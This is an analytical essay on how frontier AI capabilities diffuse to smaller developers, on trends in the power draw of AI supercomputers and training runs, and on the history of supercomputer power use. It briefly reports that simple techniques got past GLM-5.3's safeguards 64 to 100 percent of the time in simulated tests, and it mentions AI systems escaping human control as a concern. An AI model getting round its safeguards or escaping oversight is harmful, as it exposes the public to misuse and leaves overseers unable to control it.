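How much warning governments get depends on how long small developers take to reproduce what a large one has done. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) built a simple model of that delay in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, the largest developers keep their lead, and everyone else eventually reaches the capabilities the leaders had earlier.

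### One curve that moves two ways

The model is a graph with spending on training compute along the bottom and performance up the side. The curve rises because larger training runs produce better models. Its position depends on two conversions. The price of hardware determines how many FLOP an investment i buys, written f_h(i), and algorithms determine how much performance those FLOP produce:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

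Performance here means a direct measurement, such as a model's error on test data. A capability is something the model can do in the real world, such as solving coding problems. Pilz and colleagues assume that a capability appears once performance passes some threshold.

When chips get cheaper or algorithms improve, the curve of performance against cost moves up and to the left. Any given level of performance then costs less, which is called the access effect. For example, training a program to classify the photos in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Any given budget also buys higher performance, which is called the performance effect. Because both effects describe the same movement of the curve, an improvement that helps small developers catch up normally helps the leaders move ahead too.

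Pilz and colleagues then follow three actors toward an unspecified "Capability X". A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a company that adds AI to its products, spends a moderate amount. An individual or academic group spends very little. At first, nobody can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the secondary actor, and finally the individual or academic group.

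To illustrate how long this takes, suppose the three budgets stay at 100, 10 and 1, efficiency triples each year, and Capability X requires 300 units of effective compute (budget multiplied by efficiency).

| Year | Large investor | Secondary actor | Individual | Budget needed for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 300 |
| 1 | 300 | 30 | 3 | 100 |
| 2 | 900 | 90 | 9 | 33 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 270 | 27 | 11 |
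| 4 | 8,100 | 810 | 81 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 2,430 | 243 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 72,900 | 7,290 | 729 | 0.4 |

The large investor reaches X in year 1, the secondary actor just after year 3 and the individual just after year 5. The delay between any two of them is

delay in years = log(ratio of budgets) / log(yearly efficiency gain)

A tenfold difference in budget therefore means a delay of 2.1 years for any capability. When the individual gets X, the large investor still has 100 times as much effective compute.

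Pilz and colleagues note that AI investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies. If the large investor in the example tripled its budget each year instead of keeping it constant, the secondary actor would fall further behind. The secondary actor would need another 3.1 years to reach a capability that the large investor reached in year 1, and another 5.1 years for one that the large investor reached in year 3.

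### Using the delay

If the model is right, large investors will usually be the first to train models with new dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch these investors closely and make them share what they find, so that everyone else can prepare before the capabilities spread.

They also mention exceptions. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, which one H100 running as in the earlier example could do in about three days. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Large developers can also miss what their own models can do. The public might then learn about a danger only after the model is widely available, and much of the delay would be wasted.

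In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the delay an adaptation buffer. She argues against trying to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals indefinitely, which she compares to controlling uranium in a world where the amount needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could track large stocks at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She would rather use the buffer to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help the operators of power grids and other critical systems secure their computers.

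Toner's buffer runs from when experts can clearly foresee a capability to when it is widely available. Governments can lengthen it at either end, by testing and forecasting better or by delaying the release of open models. She admits the buffer may still be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once or someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

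Anthropic tried something like this in 2026. It first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to trusted defenders. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months after Anthropic announced the model, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had a downloadable model with similarly strong abilities, GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but other measurements also show a short delay. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in July,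 down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

A few months is enough to find many flaws, but very little time for every hospital and utility to fix them. Toner also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, which is a large part of what worries MIRI.

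### When the leaders lose their lead

The model's assumption that more performance is always worth having fails for some tasks. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now adds almost no accuracy. Once leaders reach such a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and everyone else catches up.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns could have a similar effect on language models in general. It compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Chips and algorithms improve equally for both. Under the paper's formula, the gap in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After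 ten years it has narrowed to 0.09, although the second developer is then spending more than 300,000 times as much as the first.

However, loss may be the wrong measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the earlier paper, proves that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit. The gap usually persists on measures without one. Suppose a leader's model makes an error on 0.1 percent of steps and a follower's on 1 percent. On a ten-step task, the leader's model succeeds about 99 percent of the time and the follower's about 90 percent. If both cut their error rates tenfold, the scores become 99.9 and 99 percent, so the follower has almost caught up. But the longest task that the leader's model can finish half the time grows from about 690 steps to 6,900, while the follower's grows from about 69 to 690,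 so the leader's advantage in steps grows tenfold.

The measure that matters depends on the danger. Helping a novice through the key steps of making a weapon may take a fixed level of skill. An attacker who has to outwit active defenders, or wants to hit as many targets as possible, benefits from every improvement. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting a rival's compute can preserve a lasting gap in these competitive cases, but only delays the rival where a fixed level of skill is enough.

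A ceiling would also leave developers with little reason to keep building larger facilities, and the frontier itself could then become small.

### When followers catch up faster

Some efficiency gains, such as distillation, mostly help small developers. In the worked example, a one-time tenfold gain that worked for the secondary actor but not for the large investor would eliminate the 2.1-year delay. Gains that work best at large scale have the opposite effect. In the model of Fogelson and colleagues, they are equivalent to the leader increasing its spending faster.

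Someone has to train a larger model before others can copy it, but copying can make the delay much shorter than the difference in training compute suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 11 times as much. Kimi came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as high on Epoch AI's overall capability index, 148 against 150. If efficiency tripled each year, an elevenfold difference would mean a delay of 2.2 years. Compute requirements may be falling faster than that, Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models, or the index may overstate Kimi's capability. One pair of models is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

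Once someone publishes or steals a model's weights, others can copy its capabilities without training their own model. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, training Kimi K2.5 took about 1,450 chips and 2.3 megawatts for four months. Anyone who downloads it needs only enough hardware to run it. A government that finds every training site can still fail to stop a dangerous capability from spreading if it lets one developer release the weights.

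A private discovery could change who reaches a capability first. In the worked example, the secondary actor would need a secret method more than ten times as efficient as everyone else's to overtake the large investor, and the individual would need one more than 100 times as efficient. Sole use of the transformer, an estimated 7.2-fold efficiency gain, would have cut the secondary actor's delay to under four months without putting it ahead. Byrnes imagines a much larger jump, to training on ten H100s for two weeks, which takes about 20,000 times less computation than a run of 10^26 FLOP. A small group that alone knew how to do this could overtake everyone, at least until others learned the method.

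Secrecy has more often helped the large developers. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Large companies can also hire more of the best researchers and design their own chips. These advantages make a small group less likely to overtake them, though they also make such a change harder for outsiders to foresee.

### The largest site and the smallest sufficient site

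People who expect ever larger training runs and people who expect hidden ones are often talking about different sites. Suppose all the efficiency gains in the worked example come from algorithms, so that power stays proportional to budget, and a budget of 100 pays for a 100-megawatt site. In year 6 the largest site still draws 100 megawatts, but the smallest site that can train a model with Capability X draws only 0.4 megawatts, down from 100. Amodei's prediction about what the richest companies will do and Scharre's about the falling cost of a given capability can therefore both come true.

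Toner makes a similar distinction between policies that target the frontier and policies that target a fixed capability. Export controls cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands. A government that wants to know who is closest to superintelligence should therefore watch the largest sites, but if it wants to prevent any group from training a model able to help with a pandemic virus, it has to worry about the smallest site where that training is possible.

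Some real disagreements remain:

- Does efficiency cause the growth in training runs? Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly improving. If the growth had other causes, such as investors' enthusiasm, it could stop while efficiency kept improving, and the largest sites would then shrink.
- What limits the biggest developers? If it is money, cheaper chips let them build more. If it is electricity, they need more computation per watt instead.
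- Will scale keep paying? Fogelson and colleagues think revenue may be the most important measure to watch, because companies can keep increasing their spending only if income grows with it.
- How quickly does the compute needed for a given capability fall? With constant budgets, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's money is 4.2 years behind if efficiency triples each year. At the 60-fold rate at the top of MIRI's range, it is only about 13 months behind.
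- Will developers spread a single training run over many sites? The 100-megawatt site in the example could become a hundred one-megawatt sites, none of them large enough to give the training run away.

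## Power use of frontier training since 2019

AI chips have become much more efficient since 2019, but the largest AI computers need far more power than they did then. In January 2019 the fastest was Summit, a US government machine in Tennessee that needed 13 megawatts. In March 2025 it was Colossus, which xAI had built in Memphis with 200,000 Nvidia chips. Colossus was over 50 times as fast as Summit and needed about 300 megawatts, 23 times as much power. A machine as fast as Summit but as efficient as Colossus would have needed less than 6 megawatts.

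### Five hundred supercomputers

Both power figures come from a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues published in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They gathered company announcements, entries in public rankings and records of well-known AI models, then searched by hand for each machine's chips, owner and starting date. A machine qualified if it was on a single campus, used chips suited to large-scale training and, when it came online, was at least 1 percent as fast as the leading machine. They measured growth among the top machines by fitting trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they came online.

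| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to early 2025 | Growth per year | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computing performance | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Power requirement | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× |

Energy efficiency improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, so a machine of fixed speed would have needed about a quarter less power each year. Almost all of this improvement came from the chips. Better cooling and power conversion added less than 5 percent a year.

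Most of the growth in power came from using more chips. The rest came from a rise in the power needed per chip, including its share of cooling and networking. That grew by about 25 percent a year (2.0 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25), even though newer chips do more computation per watt.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Their dataset covers about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Missing a thousand small clusters would not change a trend in the largest machines, but the dataset also includes only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. The starting date may matter more. Several machines from 2017 and 2018 lie well above the later trend, and Pilz and colleagues think that including earlier systems would probably lower the growth rate for the number of chips. Where an owner had not published a power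 figure, they estimated one from the number and type of chips, so the efficiency trend partly reflects manufacturers' specifications rather than measured electricity use.

### From compute growth to power growth

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, worked with Epoch AI to study how much power individual training runs need. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) puts the peak demand of the largest runs at 100 to 150 megawatts and finds that it had grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year since 2018.

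Training compute grew faster than that, by four to five times a year. Two things made up the difference: chips became more efficient, and developers let their runs go on for longer. In growth rates, the identity between power, compute and time becomes

power growth = compute growth / (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

Each year, training compute grows by a factor of 4, training runs become 1.26 times longer, and chips become 1.4 times more energy efficient. Power should therefore grow by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27 a year, which is close to the observed rate. The efficiency figure comes from nine widely used AI chips. In a broader set of 47 chips, efficiency improves by a factor of 1.26 a year, which would raise the estimate of power growth to about 2.5 times a year.

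xAI trained Grok 3 in late 2024 with about 20 times as much compute as OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier. Grok 3's cluster had a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts, about seven times the 22 megawatts that GPT-4's drew. Grok 3's run may have lasted 120 days, compared with 90 to 100 for GPT-4. Greater power and a longer run would explain all but a factor of a little over two, which must have come from more efficient chips and from using them more fully.

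EPRI's forecast assumes that compute keeps growing at the historical rate and that efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent a year. The upper figure assumes that developers switch to a less precise number format, which could roughly double the computation a chip does per joule. EPRI expects run length to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year. Many runs already last about 100 days, and a developer that trained for more than 14 or 15 months would lose to a rival that started later with better chips and algorithms.

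Thousands of random draws from these ranges give power growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year and put the largest training run in 2030 at 4 to 16 gigawatts. Extrapolating the historical trend alone gives roughly the low end. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate their trend to 9 gigawatts for the leading supercomputer in 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Neither forecast includes a detailed model of whether anyone could supply that much electricity.

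The upper part of EPRI's range assumes that developers will keep compute growing fourfold a year even if training runs stop getting longer. That would require bigger clusters, which is why the forecast exceeds the historical trend. The assumption is questionable because developers might accept slower growth in compute instead, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its own account of the forecast. The low end therefore seems the safer guide.

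### The record sites of 2026

Epoch AI tracks the largest data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures IT power, the capacity available to chips and other computing equipment, excluding cooling. In August 2024 the record was 237 megawatts, at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska. By June 2026 it was 946 megawatts, at Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI fits a growth rate to the six records in this period and finds that power grew by a factor of 2.3 per year, doubling every ten months. The confidence interval, 1.9 to 2.7, overlaps with Pilz and colleagues' interval for 2019 to 2025, so the apparent acceleration may not be real.

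The record for computing capacity has risen faster. According to Epoch AI, it grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026.

If compute at the largest sites grows 3.3 times a year and power 2.3 times, compute per watt must grow by

3.3 / 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year

This matches the 40 percent a year that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives for AI hardware in general, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates power first, then multiplies it by the efficiency of the chips the company usually buys to get computing capacity. Dividing the capacity trend by the power trend therefore mostly returns the chip specifications used in the estimate.

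The two Colossus sites allow a slightly better check because their owner disclosed which chips they hold and how many. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power in February 2025, and Colossus 2 has about 1,175. This increase also works out to roughly 1.4 times a year, though the calculation still relies on the servers' rated power rather than measured consumption.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) now ranks the New Carlisle site in Indiana first, with about 1,037 megawatts. Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 has more computing capacity than New Carlisle on less power, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents compared with about 818,000.

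All of these figures are estimates. Epoch AI expects its figure for a site to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, so New Carlisle could plausibly have between 740 and 1,450 megawatts. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and sizes of the six power records within such errors, the growth rate ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year, which is rapid even at the low end.

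### How much of a site one run uses

New Carlisle's capacity of 1,037 megawatts is more than the site draws on an average day and more than a training run there needs. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent to IT power at the sites Epoch AI tracks, while idle time and maintenance keep average consumption at about 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Operators also divide a site among training runs, experiments, and finished models that answer customers' requests.

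Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs required. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center of late 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month.

Companies have reasons to build more capacity than one training run needs. Amazon reportedly designed its campus for Anthropic so that a single enormous run could fill it, but Amazon can also use the campus for smaller models or for customers if such a run proves unnecessary. Some runs use more than one site, as Google's Gemini training runs already have.

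The capacity of the largest site could therefore keep rising even if training runs stopped using more power, and the public data do not rule this out. According to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, the largest known run in Epoch AI's database as of August 2026 drew just over 100 megawatts, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 in 2020 and a tenth of New Carlisle's capacity. EPRI gave a similar figure for the largest runs a year earlier. Developers building gigawatt sites have probably done larger runs that are missing from the database, which can include only runs with enough published detail. But the evidence that single runs need more power each year is good up to 2025 and thin after that. For 2026, there are estimates of what companies have built, but very little information about how much of it they use at once.

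### An outside estimate of training energy

Morand and colleagues provide a partial check on these trends. They calculated energy use with their own method but took their list of models from Epoch AI, so the raw data are not independent.

Morand and colleagues calculated chip-hours for 131 models by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the training run, both of which the developers had reported. For another 103, they estimated chip-hours by dividing the training FLOP by 27 percent of the chip's peak speed, a share they inferred from models with fuller records. To estimate energy use, they multiplied the chip-hours by each chip's rated power and added the energy used by the rest of the server and by cooling.

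One estimate puts the energy used to train GPT-4 at about 33 gigawatt-hours. EPRI puts the cluster's peak power at 22 megawatts, which would come to 50 gigawatt-hours over 95 days at full power. The two figures agree if the cluster averaged about two-thirds of its peak power, which is within Epoch AI's range for real data centers.

Training energy rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025, but it varied greatly among models released in the same year. Release date explains only about 32 percent of the variation.

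Morand and colleagues also looked for gains from better software. They divided each model's training compute by its number of parameters and found that this ratio had stayed level or risen. They conclude that better software has mostly made models larger. The ratio is a poor measure of algorithmic efficiency, though. Developers have learned to get better models by using more training data per parameter, which raises compute per parameter even when the compute needed for a given capability is falling.

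### Did better chips cause the growth?

The power used for frontier training and the efficiency of its hardware have risen together, as coal use and efficiency did in Jevons's Scottish ironworks. In both cases, it is uncertain whether the efficiency gains caused the increase in use. For frontier training, the answer depends on how fast power use would have grown if chips had not improved.

The estimated elasticity, here the percentage by which compute rises when energy efficiency improves by one percent, depends heavily on this unknown. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, power grew by a factor of 2.0 a year and efficiency by 1.34, which implies that compute grew by a factor of about 2.7 (they measured 2.5 directly). With these rates, the formula for energy use from the first section gives a different elasticity for each guess about the unknown.

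| Yearly power growth if chips had not improved | Implied elasticity | What better chips did to power |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7× | 0 | Saved as much as engineers would expect |
| 2.3× | 0.5 | Saved about half of that |
| 2.0× | 1 | Saved nothing |
| 1.5× | 2 | Increased it (backfire) |

Every row fits the observed trends equally well. More years of the same data would not help distinguish between the rows if both trends continued at a steady rate.

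EPRI's division assumes the case in the top row, where the growth of compute is fixed and efficiency reduces power one for one, so it cannot serve as evidence of rebound. EPRI acknowledges that a breakthrough in efficiency might speed up the growth of compute instead of slowing the growth of power. Its simpler forecast, which extends the historical growth in power, is closer to the third row.

Hardware spending on the leading machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, almost as fast as their power use, so watts per dollar of hardware stayed about the same. On a constant budget, the largest machines would have become much faster while drawing about as much power as before. Nearly all the growth in power use therefore came from growth in spending, and better chips can have caused it only by leading companies to spend more.

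More efficient chips may well have contributed to the growth in power use. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment paid for better computers, which produced more capable models, which attracted users and further investment. Better chips made each round more productive. But Pilz and colleagues name the surge in investment as the main driver, and it began after products such as GPT-3 and GitHub's coding assistant had shown that AI could make money. Savings on electricity alone can't have mattered much, because energy costs are small relative to hardware costs, as Ostrovsky notes.

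Governments and universities could buy chips similar to those companies used, but their leading machines became only 1.9 times as fast each year, compared with 2.7 times for company machines. If efficiency improved by 1.34 times a year for both, company machines needed about twice as much power each year and public ones about 1.4 times as much. The most efficient traditional supercomputers improved at nearly the same rate, 1.31 times a year between 2013 and 2023, but the speed of the top machine grew only 1.45 times a year over the longer period from 1994 to 2023. Its power demand can't have risen by much more than 10 percent a year. Similar improvements in efficiency have therefore accompanied very different growth in power use, depending on how fast the owners' budgets grew. This rules out a fixed rule that efficiency raises power use, but not rebound in AI, where demand may respond more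 strongly.

A change in efficiency that had nothing to do with demand would count as evidence. New generations of chips might provide one, because efficiency improves in steps. If developers aim for a certain amount of compute, those who get a new chip first should build clusters that need less power than expected from the trend. If they have a fixed budget of dollars or megawatts, power should stay on trend and compute should jump. But companies know about new chips long before they can buy them, and plan accordingly. An unexpected delay, or a chip that turned out much better or worse than promised, would be more informative, especially with internal documents showing how the developer changed its training budget in response. Six record sites are far too few for such a test, especially since two of them are New Carlisle exceeding its own earlier record.

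Morand and colleagues cover more models, but those models come from years with very different budgets. Comparing developers with similar budgets who trained in the same year on different chips would come closer to a real test. US export controls don't provide a clean comparison, because they keep the best chips from Chinese developers and also limit how many chips those developers can get. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, but a shortage of chips could explain that gap whatever the elasticity.

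The sites that companies plan to open in 2028 may provide better evidence. In June, Epoch AI projected that the record for computing capacity would be back near its trend by early 2028. In September, it projected that the three record sites of that year would use only about half the power that the trend predicts. If both projections hold, developers will have used part of the efficiency gain to keep power use below the trend. That would suggest an elasticity below 1, unless developers could not get more electricity.

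## What happened to the largest computers when the technology changed

Older computers offer a better test than today's AI computers of whether the frontier would stay in very large facilities if the substrate, the physical technology that does the computing, changed. Nearly all of today's AI computers run on similar silicon chips, so their history cannot show the effect of such a change. Around 1960, engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. Integrated circuits came next, then microprocessors, then graphics chips (GPUs).

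In *Supercomputers*, the computer designer Gordon Bell (2014) describes supercomputers as machines that "extend the limits of size, technology, power, and buyer budgets". By that definition, the leading machine is always large for its time. This section examines whether it stays large in megawatts and square feet when a much more efficient technology arrives.

### From SAGE to LineShine

In the late 1950s the US Air Force began to track aircraft with SAGE, a radar network that ran on a vacuum-tube computer called the AN/FSQ-7. According to MITRE, a nonprofit that grew out of the project, each site had two of these machines, one as a spare, and needed new power lines to supply 3 megawatts. LineShine in Shenzhen, the fastest machine in the current TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, uses 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

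Most of the prices below come from *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform.

| Machine | Technology | Operations per second | Power (MW) | Operations per joule | Floor area (sq ft) | Price (2023 dollars) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AN/FSQ-7, 1958 | Vacuum tubes | 7.5 × 10^4 | 3 | 0.025 | 7,500 | – | MITRE |
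| IBM Stretch, 1961 | Transistors | about 10^6 | – | – | – | $110 million | Bell |
| CDC 6600, 1964 | Transistors | 4.8 × 10^5 | – | – | – | – | Bell |
| Cray-1, 1976 | Integrated circuits | 1.6 × 10^8 | 0.11 | 1,400 | – | $37 million | Bell; price, The Next Platform |
| ASCI Red, 1997, upgraded 1999 | Microprocessors | 2.4 × 10^12 | 0.85 | 2.8 × 10^6 | 1,600 | $72 million | Bell; price, The Next Platform |
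| Earth Simulator, 2002 | Vector processors | 3.6 × 10^13 | 3.2 | 1.1 × 10^7 | – | – | Bell |
| Roadrunner, 2008 | Microprocessors and accelerators | 1.1 × 10^15 | 2.5 | 4.5 × 10^8 | 6,000 | $140 million | Bell; price, The Next Platform |
| Tianhe-2, 2013 | Microprocessors and accelerators | 3.4 × 10^16 | 17.8 | 1.9 × 10^9 | – | – | Bell |
| Frontier, 2022 | GPUs | 1.35 × 10^18 | – | – | – | about $600 million | TOP500; price, The Next Platform |
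| El Capitan, 2024 | Combined CPU and GPU chips | 1.81 × 10^18 | 29.7 | 6.1 × 10^10 | – | about $600 million | TOP500; price, The Next Platform |
| LineShine, 2026 | CPUs only | 2.20 × 10^18 | 42.2 | 5.2 × 10^10 | – | – | TOP500 |

Speeds are in instructions per second for the AN/FSQ-7 and Stretch, and in floating-point operations per second for the later machines. Stretch's price is its 1956 cost of $10 million, adjusted for inflation with the US consumer price index. The prices of Frontier and El Capitan are estimates, assuming the government paid a fifth more than the planned $500 million for each.

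LineShine performs about two trillion times as many operations per joule as the AN/FSQ-7 did, and it draws 14 times as much power. At LineShine's efficiency, the AN/FSQ-7's 75,000 operations per second would take 1.4 millionths of a watt. In the one-cost formula from the first section, the increases in efficiency and power correspond to an elasticity of about 1.1.

That gain in efficiency works out to a doubling every 1.7 years. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, found nearly the same rate in a sample of mostly ordinary computers. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946, the year of the early electronic computer ENIAC, to 2009, a trend engineers now call Koomey's law. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era and improved even faster during the switch to transistors.

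### The first change of technology

Power did not rise steadily, however. The Cray-1 was about 2,000 times as fast as the AN/FSQ-7, but its power supplies delivered 114 kilowatts, a twenty-sixth of what a SAGE site needed. No later machine in the table used more power than a SAGE site until the Earth Simulator in 2002.

The comparison exaggerates the fall somewhat, because the SAGE figure covers a whole site with two computers and 150 display consoles, and most other computers of the 1950s needed far less power. But even half of a site's power supply is 13 times the Cray-1's. So for a good part of the history of computing, it is wrong to claim that leading machines stay large regardless of the substrate.

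More efficient components made the fall possible. In Koomey's sample, computers introduced between 1959 and 1961 differed about a hundredfold in the electricity they used per computation, mainly because some still had tubes and others had transistors. Nobody used the savings to build a Cray-1 with 26 times as many circuits, apparently because it would not have been much faster. Nearly all programs ran on one processor with one memory, and signals took longer to cross a bigger machine. Designers who wanted speed therefore needed short wires and tightly packed parts, which overheated. According to Bell, Seymour Cray's earlier CDC 6600 was too dense for air cooling and circulated Freon through cooling plates instead.

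Money could not solve this problem. IBM's president complained in a 1963 memo that his company had lost the lead to a laboratory with a total staff of 34.

### When buyers could add processors

That limit went away when engineers learned to make many cheap microprocessors work on one problem. Skeptics had a strong argument based on Amdahl's law. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast. In 1987 a team at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, ran programs 400 to 600 times as fast on 1,024 linked computers as on one. They made the problems larger, so that the sequential part became a tiny share of the work. The fastest computer of 2013 had 3.1 million processor cores.

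After that, anyone who could pay for more processors could have a faster computer. Yearly growth rates calculated from the table show the effect.

| Period | Speed | Operations per joule | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AN/FSQ-7 to Cray-1, 1958–1976 | 1.53× | 1.84× | 0.83× |
| Cray-1 to ASCI Red, 1976–1999 | 1.52× | 1.39× | 1.09× |
| ASCI Red to Tianhe-2, 1999–2013 | 1.98× | 1.59× | 1.24× |
| Tianhe-2 to LineShine, 2013–2026 | 1.38× | 1.29× | 1.07× |

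Efficiency alone is a poor guide to changes in power. It improved quickly in both the first and third periods, yet power fell in the first and rose fastest in the third, because buyers in the third period could and did keep adding processors, doubling speed every year. Leading AI computers since 2019 have gained efficiency at about the same rate as the supercomputers of the last period, but their power has doubled each year.

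Slower progress in chips also played a part. Koomey reanalyzed his data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that the doubling time for energy efficiency had lengthened to 2.6 years after 2000. Until about then, the power each transistor used had fallen roughly in proportion to its size.

Power use still fell when a more efficient design arrived, but each dip was shorter than the one before. The dip after vacuum tubes lasted 44 years. The next lasted four. In 2005 IBM's BlueGene/L, built from large numbers of modest processors, was eight times as fast as the Earth Simulator and needed 1.4 megawatts instead of 3.2, but by 2009 the record holder, Jaguar, needed 7. The last dip lasted one year. Fujitsu's record machine of 2011 needed 12.7 megawatts, and in 2012 Titan, which had GPUs, was 1.7 times as fast on 8.2 megawatts. In 2013 Tianhe-2 needed 17.8.

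A worse technology does not necessarily mean a slower machine either. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that export controls kept LineShine's builders from buying American GPUs. LineShine's processors do about 15 percent less computation per joule than El Capitan's, but its builders still took first place by making a machine that uses 42 percent more power.

### Was price steadier than power?

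Between the Cray-1 and El Capitan, the price of a leading machine rose about 16-fold after inflation, while its power consumption rose 260-fold.

For a time, supercomputers had a customary price, which in 1992 was about $30 million ($65 million in 2023 dollars). Some manufacturers were then offering larger machines for $50 to $300 million, according to *Ultracomputers* (Bell 1992). Bell thought the government would be foolish to buy one, because he expected a machine with a peak speed of 10^12 FLOP per second to be available at the customary price in three years. ASCI Red passed that speed a little later than he expected and cost only slightly more.

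Bell was right about the price of that speed but misjudged how long buyers would keep to the customary price. Roadrunner and El Capitan cost as much as the machines he had warned against. The buyer had also changed. The US Department of Energy started the program behind ASCI Red in the mid-1990s to simulate nuclear weapons, when it saw no American company that could supply the computers it wanted.

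Budgets still set a limit. IBM withdrew from a contract for a supercomputer at the University of Illinois because the machine would have cost about $1.67 billion in today's money. The university bought one from Cray for about $205 million.

Watts per dollar also rose. The Cray-1 needed about 3 watts for every $1,000 of its price, ASCI Red 12, Roadrunner 18 and El Capitan about 50. The same budget would therefore have bought a machine that used about 16 times as much power as the Cray-1, even though each operation took tens of millions of times less energy. Most of this increase came before 2010, in decades when the price of computation fell faster than the energy it took.

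The prices are rough. The Next Platform warns that contracts often include storage, software or later upgrades, and that suppliers sometimes sell these machines at a loss. Intel wrote off $300 million of a $500 million contract for Aurora, now the fourth-fastest machine.

### The exascale power limit

Power use might have grown even faster if the US government had not limited it. In 2014 Bell expected the first exascale computers (at least 10^18 FLOP per second) by 2020 and thought they would need 50 to 100 megawatts. The Department of Energy's early target was 20 megawatts, largely because of the electricity bill. By 2018 the department wanted 25 to 30 megawatts and had set a ceiling of 40, according to The Next Platform's *HPC Provides Big Bang, But Needs Big Bucks, Too*.

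The Next Platform assumed that the machines would draw as much power as the ceiling allowed. El Capitan stayed well below it, using about 30 megawatts for 1.8 exaflops, or 16 megawatts per exaflop. LineShine uses 19 megawatts per exaflop. Engineers met the original efficiency target, and both buyers then built machines larger than one exaflop.

The limit was a choice, since a 50-megawatt power supply was technically possible. Cloud companies' largest clusters were already 10 to 50 megawatts in 2014, when Tianhe-2 led the ranking with less than 18 megawatts. The largest government computers have not been the largest computing facilities for at least a decade.

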